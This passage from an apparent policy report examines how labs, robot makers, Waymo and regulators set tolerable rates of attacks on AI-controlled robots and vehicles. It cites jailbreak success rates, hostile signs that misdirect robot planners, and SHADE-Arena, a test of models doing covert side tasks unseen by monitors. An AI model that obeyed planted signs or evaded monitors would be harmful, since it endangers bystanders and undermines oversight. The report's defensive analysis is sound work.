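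In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three laboratories disclosed about the models they offered at the time. Anthropic gave attack success rates by type of task, for single and repeated attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not report how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model and reported improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute rates.

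Anthropic's approach is the most useful of the three, because a customer can compare the published rates with its own limit. But it makes Anthropic look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Outside testers can provide some of the rates that companies don't publish. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns.

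### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic publishes its ratings of catastrophic risks in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In a report published on 14 August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, so these ratings don't cover robots that obey hostile signs. But they show how a laboratory argues about risk when it can't measure a failure rate.

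When a company describes a risk only in words, people can't easily tell what would count as a mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low, and had access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". If both sides had given a probability, readers could see how far apart they were. Similarly, a robot maker that rated the risk of a hijack as "low" might mean one injury in 100 years or one in 100,000 years.

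Google DeepMind partly defends such caution in a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. It says its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to work on first. Robot makers also have little historical data for estimating the number of attacks per year. But a company can publish a wide range instead of a single number, which would still give buyers more information than an adjective.

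According to The Next Web, the August report also disclosed that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and changed its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

A robot maker could make the same mistake, because a residual attack success rate applies only when every defense is on. Suppose attacks succeed 3% of the time with the guardrail and 90% without it. If the guardrail is off on 2% of robots, the fleet average is about 4.7%, and an attacker who can tell which robots are unprotected succeeds 90% of the time. A company therefore needs to check both how well the guardrail works and whether it is running.

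Anthropic's February report lists conditions that would invalidate its conclusions, and this list is the nearest thing in the report to a numerical limit. According to VentureBeat, one condition is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks without a monitor noticing. (This is not the Shade attacker described earlier.) Opus 4.6 scored 18%. Another condition is having fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of the model's behavior.

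A robot maker could use this idea even if it can't justify an exact pass mark. It might state that its safety argument no longer holds if an adaptive attacker succeeds in more than 5% of campaigns, or if anyone publishes a sign that successfully attacks robots already in use. Customers would then know when to ask for a new assessment.

### What Google DeepMind tests in its robot models

Google released the Gemini Robotics 2 family on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the family's planning model "our safest model" because it scored higher than its predecessor and competing models on two safety tests. One measures how well a model follows physical safety constraints, and the other how well it detects people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, copied the scores from Google's charts:

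| Test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within 1 meter | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

The older model, a robot planner that Google released only in April, followed safety instructions less than half the time. A successor that scored 60% would also have been Google's safest. The comparison with other companies' models is more informative. ER 2 still leads, but by only two percentage points on safety instructions.

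Even 93% is modest for safety equipment. If every error were a missed person, the model would miss 7% of people, which is good enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2, which most industrial robots need. Some errors may be false alarms, and a benchmark score isn't a failure rate in use. But the result supports the advice to rely on a separate certified scanner rather than the model.

Google also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada explains that it tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers monitoring the robot's surroundings. These skills could help against an attacker, because a delivery robot that asks its operator about an unexpected notice will be harder to misdirect than one that obeys it.

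However, neither announcement mentions an attacker when describing the benchmark, and Utomo notes that Google's launch announcement gives no score for it. Google refers readers to a separate safety technical report for details. As publicly described, ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the planner behaves sensibly in an uncertain situation. An attacker would try to make the planner confident about the wrong action, which requires a different test.

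In the model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, Google DeepMind mentions red-teaming and lists collision rates, quality of motion and performance in unfamiliar conditions as measures, but no attack success rate. Most of the evaluation used standing robots with two arms, so the card excludes the risks of robots that move around. The company also says that the model avoids many of the usual risks of harmful content because it produces movements rather than text. This reasoning applies to insults or bomb recipes, but not to the physical harm that a hijacked robot could cause by moving.

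Researchers outside the laboratories have also begun to test AI models on robots. *Inspect Robots* (October 2026) tested six models on four unsafe instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped doll. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused that instruction in most trials, though perhaps not all. The test measures refusals rather than resistance to a persistent attacker. Still, the researchers set up the benchmark and ran the first model in under two days, so a robot maker could hardly argue that such a test takes too much work.

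### Terms that leave the decision to the deployer

In the planner's model card, Google DeepMind requires users to exercise discretion before using its robotics models commercially or in public. It forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

These terms clearly exclude the driverless taxi and the hospital robot that carries medicine, and probably exclude the humanoid in a home, which could fall on someone. Read broadly, they could exclude nearly every useful robot, because a robot able to lift a watering can could drop it on a laptop. The deployer can respond by adding a fence, a scanner or a force limit and arguing that a malfunction is no longer likely to hurt anyone, but that safety argument then comes from the deployer rather than from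 Google.

Google also tells users on Google DeepMind's safety page that it hasn't tested its robotics models on every make of robot. According to Utomo, the developer documentation makes developers responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. It also requires them to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people come near the robot. A laboratory can do that easily, but the operator of a delivery robot can't get consent from everyone on the pavement.

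Leaving part of the decision to the deployer makes sense because Google doesn't know whether a customer will attach the model to a small plastic arm or a heavy humanoid, or whether the robot will hold a sponge or a knife. Under the new ISO 10218, companies similarly validate applications rather than robots.

The deployer is badly placed to judge how easily someone could fool the model, because it can't retrain the model and few deployers could afford an attacker like the one Gray Swan trained. The laboratory can best estimate how often an attack campaign succeeds, while the deployer knows more about how many attacks to expect and what would stop a hijacked robot. A fair division would be for the laboratory to publish the success rate for a stated attacker, which a ban on dangerous uses doesn't provide, and for the deployer to work out the rest.

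The word "malfunction" leaves another gap. A robot that follows a sign planted by an attacker may be reading the sign correctly and moving as its designers intended, so a deployer could claim that it did not malfunction. A clearer term would cover any output that could cause injury, including output caused by an attacker.

Google also controls access in stages. Anyone can use the planner through its programming interface, but only selected partners and testers get the two models that produce movements. This limits how many robots an attack could affect. It does less to stop attackers from practicing, because the publicly available planner interprets requests and decides what to do next.

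### What robot makers disclose

Buyers of humanoids often can't find out how well the robots do their ordinary jobs. Utomo looked for success rates on individual tasks and found none from Figure, Tesla or Unitree. Figure had published videos of its robot at work, including a four-minute video of it using a dishwasher. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, reported its results relative to another system. Google published 11 absolute success rates, from 32% for using a dustpan to 92% for unscrewing a light bulb.

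Utomo works for a company that sells AI for customer service, and the comparison covers performance rather than security. These companies may also have unpublished release criteria. But a buyer who doesn't know how often a robot completes a harmless task can't estimate how often it would complete a harmful one.

Google's figures also show that a single average can hide large differences between tasks. The same robot hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, because screwing it in requires precise alignment. Many harmful acts, such as knocking something over, are closer in difficulty to unscrewing the bulb. A robot that is clumsy at useful work may therefore be more capable of sabotage than its average success rate suggests.

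Companies have little incentive to be this open. Utomo points out that people criticized Google for the low scores it chose to disclose, while its competitors showed videos. The same could happen to the first robot maker that publishes a residual attack success rate of 5%, even if its competitors' robots are far easier to hijack.

A manufacturer's response to a known flaw can also show what risk it is willing to leave in place. Unitree said only new hardware could fix the G1's radio flaw, so existing owners have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with less information than Unitree has.

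### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published much more about how it decides. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the company's safety case, and a later paper explains how it approves each release. Waymo (2025) says no other self-driving company has shared as much detail about its safety processes. Waymo aims for "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry and its regulators define safety.

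The twelve criteria come from Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Six concern how the car drives:

- avoiding collisions when another road user creates a conflict
- predicted crashes per million miles, by severity
- improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars
- obeying traffic rules
- behavior near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- situations that could cause serious injuries

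Five more concern whether engineers properly analyze hazards, check requirements, resolve bugs, manage known risks and monitor cars in service. The last concerns cybersecurity.

For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the road. This partly answers the objection that drunk and distracted drivers make the human average too easy to beat. Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human rate adjusted for the conditions in which its cars drive. It also checks whether each software version is better or worse than earlier ones.

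The people responsible for each method report their results and recommend targets. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

Besides approving or rejecting a new version, the board can limit it to certain roads or weather, release it to part of the fleet first, or cap its total miles. If a new version might cause two injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles would limit the expected number of crashes to 0.2 while engineers collect more evidence.

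A mileage cap gives less protection against an attack on the whole fleet than against ordinary crashes. Ten cars that each drive 10,000 miles cover the same distance as 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles. The expected number of ordinary crashes is the same, but an attacker who hijacked every car at once would control 100 times as many cars in the larger fleet. The number of cars on the road at one time therefore needs its own limit.

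Favarò and colleagues don't publish Waymo's targets. They argue that companies and regulators first have to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum values. They write that nobody can yet combine different risks into a single number, so the final judgment is partly qualitative. One failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

This is a reasonable description of how people make complicated safety decisions, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether a version passed comfortably or barely. Waymo also rates some risks in words. Any individual risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it goes to a formal review with a deadline. These levels correspond to crash rates, but Waymo does not publish the conversion.

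### Where attacks enter

Under the cybersecurity criterion, Waymo's engineers consider how hard an attack would be to develop and carry out, and how severe the consequences could be. If they have enough information, they may also estimate the probability that someone will try, which is the most uncertain input. This approach resembles the ISO/SAE 21434 method described earlier. The published criterion doesn't mention an attack success rate.

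Hostile signs don't fit neatly into the scheme. Favarò and colleagues assign cybersecurity to the "architectural layer", which includes the vehicle, sensors, computers and overall software design. They put most of the driving criteria in a separate "behavioral layer". A hostile sign changes the vehicle's behavior without altering its architecture. Waymo's hazard analysis covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it could catch this kind of attack, but only if the analysts think to include it.

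Unlike many tests of robot guardrails, Waymo's criterion for improper stops sets target rates for unwanted stops, with a particular focus on places near fast roads. An attacker who halted a taxi with a false warning would therefore cause an event that Waymo already treats as a safety problem.

### What the crash record can show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's count using the exact Poisson method and don't include uncertainty in the figure for human drivers.

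| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists by 86%. Chance can't explain these reductions. The data are also more trustworthy than most company statistics, because Waymo has to report crashes to the federal government and publishes the files needed to repeat the analysis.

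The comparison has limits. It covers city streets rather than freeways, in places with little snow, and combines many software versions. The human figures include every kind of driver, and Waymo had to estimate how many injury crashes people never reported to the police. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars rely on roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

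Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful test. Human drivers would have caused roughly three deaths over the same distance at the national rate, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

Waymo's crash record includes any attacks that took place during the miles it covers, so it is good evidence that attacks, at their current frequency, haven't canceled out the cars' safety benefit. It can't show what would happen if someone found an attack that worked on the whole fleet. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. If one attack on a fleet of 4,000 taxis made about one car in 70 crash seriously, it would cancel out that entire benefit.

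There is no evidence that such an attack is possible, and Waymo can suspend its service if it detects one. But human drivers have no comparable weakness, so comparing Waymo's cars with them leaves out this risk until an attack happens. Waymo says that its crash record doesn't establish whether the cars are "safe enough", and that the company makes that judgment through its safety case before each release.

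Waymo also argues against waiting until its technology is perfect. It cites a RAND study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is persuasive for ordinary crashes, where each extra mile brings a similar benefit, but less so for attacks, because a larger fleet gives an attacker more cars to hijack and perhaps a stronger reason to try.

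### Is "better than the last model" a safety criterion?

The companies rely on five main ways of justifying a deployment, and most combine several of them.

| Justification | Example | Weakness against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement on an earlier model | Safety scores for Gemini Robotics ER 2 | The earlier model may have been easy to attack |
| Comparison with people | Waymo's crash rates | No one can hijack thousands of human drivers at once |
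| Worst plausible harm | Waymo's grading of hazards and bugs | An attacker may cause harm that the engineers thought implausible |
| Restricted use | Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical work | The terms bind customers, not attackers |
| Staged release | The beta version of Claude for Chrome | A patient attacker can wait for the full release |

Critics are right that improvement alone isn't a safety criterion, because a company could improve every model and never reach a tolerable level of risk. If attacks succeed 60% of the time on one robot and 40% on its successor, the successor is better, but letting it carry knives would still be unwise.

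GAMAB, the French rule that judges a new transport system against an existing one, works for trains because people had already accepted the risk of the old trains over years of use. Someone could cite the rule to defend the laboratories, but nobody had accepted the risk of a robot planner released three months before its replacement.

Replacing a model already in use can reduce risk even if the new one isn't good enough for wider use. If 1,000 robots are running a model that obeys 10% of hostile signs, switching them to one that obeys 3% helps, provided nothing else gets worse. That comparison is enough to justify the update, but the company also needs an estimate of the remaining harm before it buys another 9,000 robots or moves any to busier streets.

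Comparing a system with people is a stronger test because the benchmark doesn't depend on the company's own earlier work. But *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) criticizes two sets of rules for automated vehicles that use human driving as the baseline, because they don't make clear how developers should handle anything beyond overall accident statistics. For example, a robot could injure fewer people than a human worker would and still have a flaw that lets attackers take it over.

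Of the developers discussed here, Waymo makes the most sensible use of earlier versions. Its engineers compare a new version with the last one to detect anything that has become worse, then compare it with human drivers to judge whether it is good enough. A robot maker could similarly rerun old attacks on each new version to find regressions, then have a fresh adaptive attacker test whether the attack success rate is within a limit the company set in advance.

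## What do regulators require?

Most regulators require the remaining risk to be "acceptable", "appropriate" or "reasonable", and usually let the manufacturer judge this first. Many of their rules mention attackers, but none of the laws described here sets a maximum attack success rate. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles come closest, by suggesting a limit on deaths per hour.

### The EU's AI Act

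Most of the AI Act's safety requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. An AI system usually counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of such a system to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures and inform users. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who makes that judgment. In practice, the provider judges first, and an outside assessor or a national authority may disagree.

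Article 9 does require figures, but the provider chooses them. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The maker of a surgical robot could decide, for instance, that an adaptive attacker may succeed in no more than 0.5% of campaigns. The article doesn't rule out 5%, but the maker would have to justify that limit for a robot that performs surgery. Because the limit must be set before testing, the maker also couldn't pick one just above the measured rate.

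The European Commission's *Article 15* separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a sign made to mislead a robot. It is less clear whether an owner who jailbreaks a robot is an unauthorized third party. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, think jailbreaks fit best under cybersecurity. Providers must consider jailbreaks either way, because Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

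The required level of cybersecurity is "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues read this as accepting that complex models can't resist every attack, since nobody can foresee them all and attackers adapt to defenses. The right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

They also notice that the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers, perhaps because a provider has less control over strangers than over its own product. As with ISO 21448, different rules cover an innocent misleading sign and an identical hostile one, and under the Act the innocent sign falls under the stricter duty. Because the robot can't tell the signs apart, the provider has to design for the stricter duty in both cases.

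The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't define "consistently". If the term includes resistance to newly discovered attacks, the provider has to keep retesting. Another article requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity the provider tested. The instructions would be a natural place to publish a residual attack success rate, but the Act doesn't prescribe that measure.

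### Robots as machinery

None of these requirements applies yet, and most robots will never come under them directly. The July 2026 Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

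The Omnibus also moved machinery, including industrial arms and delivery robots, to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, and Articles 9 and 15 are not among them. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement. Articles 9 and 15 will still apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices and toys.

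The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its text on EUR-Lex requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A section on protection against corruption requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software from accidental or deliberate changes, and the machine must record any interference. That section is aimed at flaws like those that let intruders take over Unitree's robots. It does little against a hostile sign, which changes no software, so the requirement to withstand malicious attempts matters more for that kind of attack.

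Under an extra rule, the control system of a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The rule makes no allowance for rare failures, so a robot limited to pavements would break it by following a sign into the road even once. A conventional program that keeps the robot off roads, whatever the AI model outputs, would be a good way to comply. The rule would hardly restrict a humanoid sold for general housework, because almost anything in a home could be part of its task.

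The regulation allows an exception to this rule when the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet. The manufacturer must then get as close to the objective as possible.

A European Parliament summary lists six kinds of machinery that an outside body must assess, including safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it goes on sale, and the answer affects whether the manufacturer or an outside body assesses such a component. Because this category is limited to safety components, a manufacturer that relies on a conventional scanner to protect people may avoid outside assessment of its AI planner. This is sensible if the scanner prevents the possible injuries, but a scanner doesn't stop a hijacked robot from unlocking a door.

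Manufacturers can't simply wait for the missing standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks using current technical standards, and to also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.

### Vulnerabilities the maker knows about

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, so it applies to most commercial robots. It excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products. From 11 December 2027, products must have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they reach the market (EUR-Lex). A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

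Read literally, this rule is very strict for AI. If a delivery robot obeys 3 of 100 hostile signs in a test, its maker knows of three exploitable weaknesses and can't sell the robot until it removes them. The rule wouldn't stop a competitor that found none because it ran an easier test. The Act limits this incentive to run easy tests by requiring effective and regular security tests. It also applies the rule "on the basis of" a risk assessment and "where applicable", which leaves some room for judgment. No court has decided whether a tendency to obey printed signs is a vulnerability, but the definition includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit.

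The European Commission published non-binding guidance in July 2026 that softens the rule in one way. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability just before launch may weigh its danger against the reasons for fixing it slightly later.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that manufacturers must measure residual risk against a regulatory threshold rather than their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. The maker of a delivery robot, for example, might have to stop it from taking any directions from written text. But the Act defines the threshold only as an appropriate level of cybersecurity and doesn't give a number.

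A protected workplace can count in the manufacturer's favor if it is real and documented. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) gives the example of a product whose manual tells customers to use it only on trusted networks, and that instruction can't replace a login on the controls. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could justify a higher attack success rate for a robot in a locked warehouse than for one on a street, but not by telling owners in the manual to keep the robot away from misleading signs.

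Under the guidance, manufacturers also can't rely on repeating the same tests. They have to check whether new threats require new ones, which is good advice because results from fixed sets of attacks are poor predictors of how often adaptive attacks succeed.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those in products already on the market. They must send the first warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the vulnerability. A video showing that a sign can be used to attack a robot wouldn't trigger this duty, but evidence that someone had used the sign on a robot in the street might. If the authorities published totals, these reports could supply some of the missing data on how often people attack robots.

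### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 requires car makers to run a certified cybersecurity management system and to get approval for each type of vehicle. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer must identify the vehicle's critical parts, assess the risks exhaustively and take proportionate measures, often using ISO/SAE 21434. An approval authority then decides whether this is enough. The regulation lists many threats, most of which involve communications, software updates, stored data or physical access, but it doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate for any of them.

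Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criterion, but the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving existing buses, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 taxis, each working 4,000 hours a year, could cause 1.6 deaths a year.

The figure covers all deaths, not only those caused by attacks. Under the earlier assumptions for a driverless taxi, and assuming one serious injury in ten is fatal, attacks alone would cause as many deaths as the figure allows if 1.3% of campaigns succeeded. A manufacturer would need a much lower rate to leave room for deaths from ordinary crashes.

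In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft worldwide regulation on automated driving and sent it for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case and uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark instead of setting a limit on crashes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets nearly the same test. The government must write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall. Ministers then authorize each vehicle. The government plans to start running the full system in the second half of 2027.

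The careful-driver standard doesn't mention attackers, but it works surprisingly well for hostile signs. A careful driver wouldn't follow a handwritten sign into a crowd, so a car that did would fall below the standard. If the sign looked exactly like an official diversion, a careful driver might follow it too. But the standard, like Waymo's comparison with human drivers, doesn't cover attacks on a whole fleet.

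In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them. If a defect poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety, the manufacturer must recall the vehicle, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order it to do so. The agency's cybersecurity advice is voluntary, and federal safety standards set no limit on successful attacks. Starting with the 2027 model year, a Department of Commerce rule bans some software from connected cars because of its links to China or Russia, regardless of how easily someone could attack it.

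Vehicles can be recalled for a security flaw before anyone is harmed. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although nobody was known to have used the flaw maliciously. One demonstration was enough, and no one had to estimate an attack success rate. But the vehicles were already on the road, so this kind of regulation offers little protection against an attacker who finds the flaw first.

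### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers of connected medical devices to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than the probability that someone will. Its reasoning resembles Ladkin's. A powered exoskeleton that anyone nearby could control with a phone would rate as highly exploitable even if nobody had ever tried to do so.

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance for devices already in use, whether the remaining risk is "controlled" depends on exploitability and the severity of the possible injury. If the risk is not controlled, the agency expects the manufacturer to warn customers within 30 days and fix the problem within 60. Before a new device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to provide "reasonable assurance" that it is secure, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough.

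This avoids estimating the number of attackers, but it makes an average attack success rate less useful, because a single reusable phrase is enough to make a hospital robot highly exploitable.

### China

China's compulsory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026. Like UN Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also specifies technical measures and tests. For example, manufacturers must deal with serious vulnerabilities within six months of their publication in a recognized automotive database. An inspector can check that deadline much more easily than whether a risk is "appropriate", but the deadline doesn't cover vulnerabilities that nobody has published.

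Rules for humanoids are at an earlier stage, since China is still consulting on the compulsory standards mentioned earlier.

### Words or numbers?

| Rules | Standard for the remaining risk | Attackers named? | Number? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Acceptable" risk, "appropriate" cybersecurity | Yes | Provider sets its own | Provider, usually with an outside assessor |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Eliminate hazards or minimize risks | Yes | No | Manufacturer, with an outside assessor for some AI |
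| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Yes | No | Manufacturer, with an outside assessor for some products |
| UN Regulation 155 | Proportionate measures | Yes | No | Approval authority |
| EU automated vehicle rules | No unreasonable risk | Through Regulation 155 | 10^-7 deaths per hour, as an indication | Approval authority |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | As safe as a careful and competent driver | Not in the safety test | No | Government |
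| US vehicle safety law | No "unreasonable risk" | No | No | Manufacturer first, then NHTSA |
| FDA guidance | "Reasonable assurance" of security | Yes | Deadlines only | FDA |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | Specified measures and tests | Yes | Six months for published flaws | Government |

Lawmakers prefer words to numerical limits partly because one law has to cover very different machines. In the earlier four-machine example, a limit of 1% would be needlessly strict for the vacuum cleaner and the warehouse arm, but too lax for the humanoid and the taxi. A requirement worded as "appropriate" can also become stricter as defenses improve, without a new vote in parliament. Politicians also have an obvious reason to avoid a numerical limit, since it would require them to state how many deaths they will tolerate.

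A fixed limit on the attack success rate would also be easy to game. With its guardrails on, Claude Opus 5 would have met a legal limit of 1% of attempts against Gray Swan's earlier attacker but far exceeded it against the stronger one. Companies that passed might also stop improving, even if an easily added defense could halve the rate.

Vague rules leave a company to judge for itself whether its risks are acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a legal analysis of the draft Act, called the original test for acceptable risk unworkable. It recommended that the test take account of reasonableness, costs and benefits, that regulators give more guidance, and that the people affected be more involved. The final Act partly does this by limiting Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information.

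*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using older principles, including the British ALARP rule. That would give providers a method, but the result could conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act. Under ALARP, a grossly disproportionate cost justifies leaving a risk in place, whereas the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't accept cost alone as a reason.

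A common number would make it easier to compare products and enforce the law. If every company had to report the result of the same test, honest companies would also no longer look worse than competitors that disclose nothing.

Aviation offers a compromise. The rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in official guidance as about one per billion flight hours. They can revise the guidance without changing the law. A similar approach could work for robots if the guidance also specified the attacker, the number of attempts and what counts as a successful attack. Regulators should settle those first, because a limit means very little without them. They could then set different limits for different kinds of robot.

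The Omnibus hints at how lawmakers might word such a duty. Its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, can apply even when the provider never intended that use. Adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images, taking account of foreseeable ways around them. A similar rule for robots would require evidence from tests with an adaptive attacker, though someone would still have to define "sufficiently".

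### Judging the decision after an injury

A court may reach a different conclusion from the manufacturer or the regulator. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while those placed on the market earlier stay under the previous rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. To decide whether the product was defective, a court mainly considers whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

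Suppose a delivery robot obeys an attacker's sign, drives into the road and knocks over a cyclist. The manufacturer could show that only 3% of such signs work and that competing robots do worse. A court might accept that nobody can expect perfect resistance to attacks, but still find that other road users are entitled to expect a software barrier that no sign can override. If the robot was defective, the attacker's role wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the cyclist.

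The manufacturer's responsibility can continue after the sale, so an attack success rate that was defensible at launch may not stay defensible. Freshfields points out that a company that can still update a product may be liable for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update. If someone publishes a working attack sign in March and the manufacturer could have blocked it in April but didn't, the manufacturer will be in a weak position when the sign causes an injury in May.

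Manufacturers gain little legal protection by avoiding tests. They have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that depends on what was known in general, regardless of what the company chose to find out. Published attacks on robots make this defense hard to use.

Good records can help a company defend itself. Freshfields describes advice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to document each decision about a vulnerability, including accepted risks, with a named owner and a review date. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, however, so a note that the company accepted a 3% rate to meet a launch date would help the cyclist. A better reason, such as a scanner that prevents most injuries, would support the company's case.

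In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable harm. Suppose 10,000 robots injure five people a year, and a $200 device in each robot would prevent four of those injuries. Over five years, the company would spend $2 million to prevent 20 injuries, or $100,000 per injury. A jury would probably consider that expense reasonable if the injuries were broken hips, but perhaps not if they were bruises.

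Liability gives a company's owners less reason to prevent a rare hijacking of its whole fleet than a steady number of small accidents. A company with $50 million in assets and insurance can't pay $1 billion in damages, so most of the loss would fall on the victims or the public. A regulator therefore can't rely on lawsuits to make owners guard against mass hijackings.
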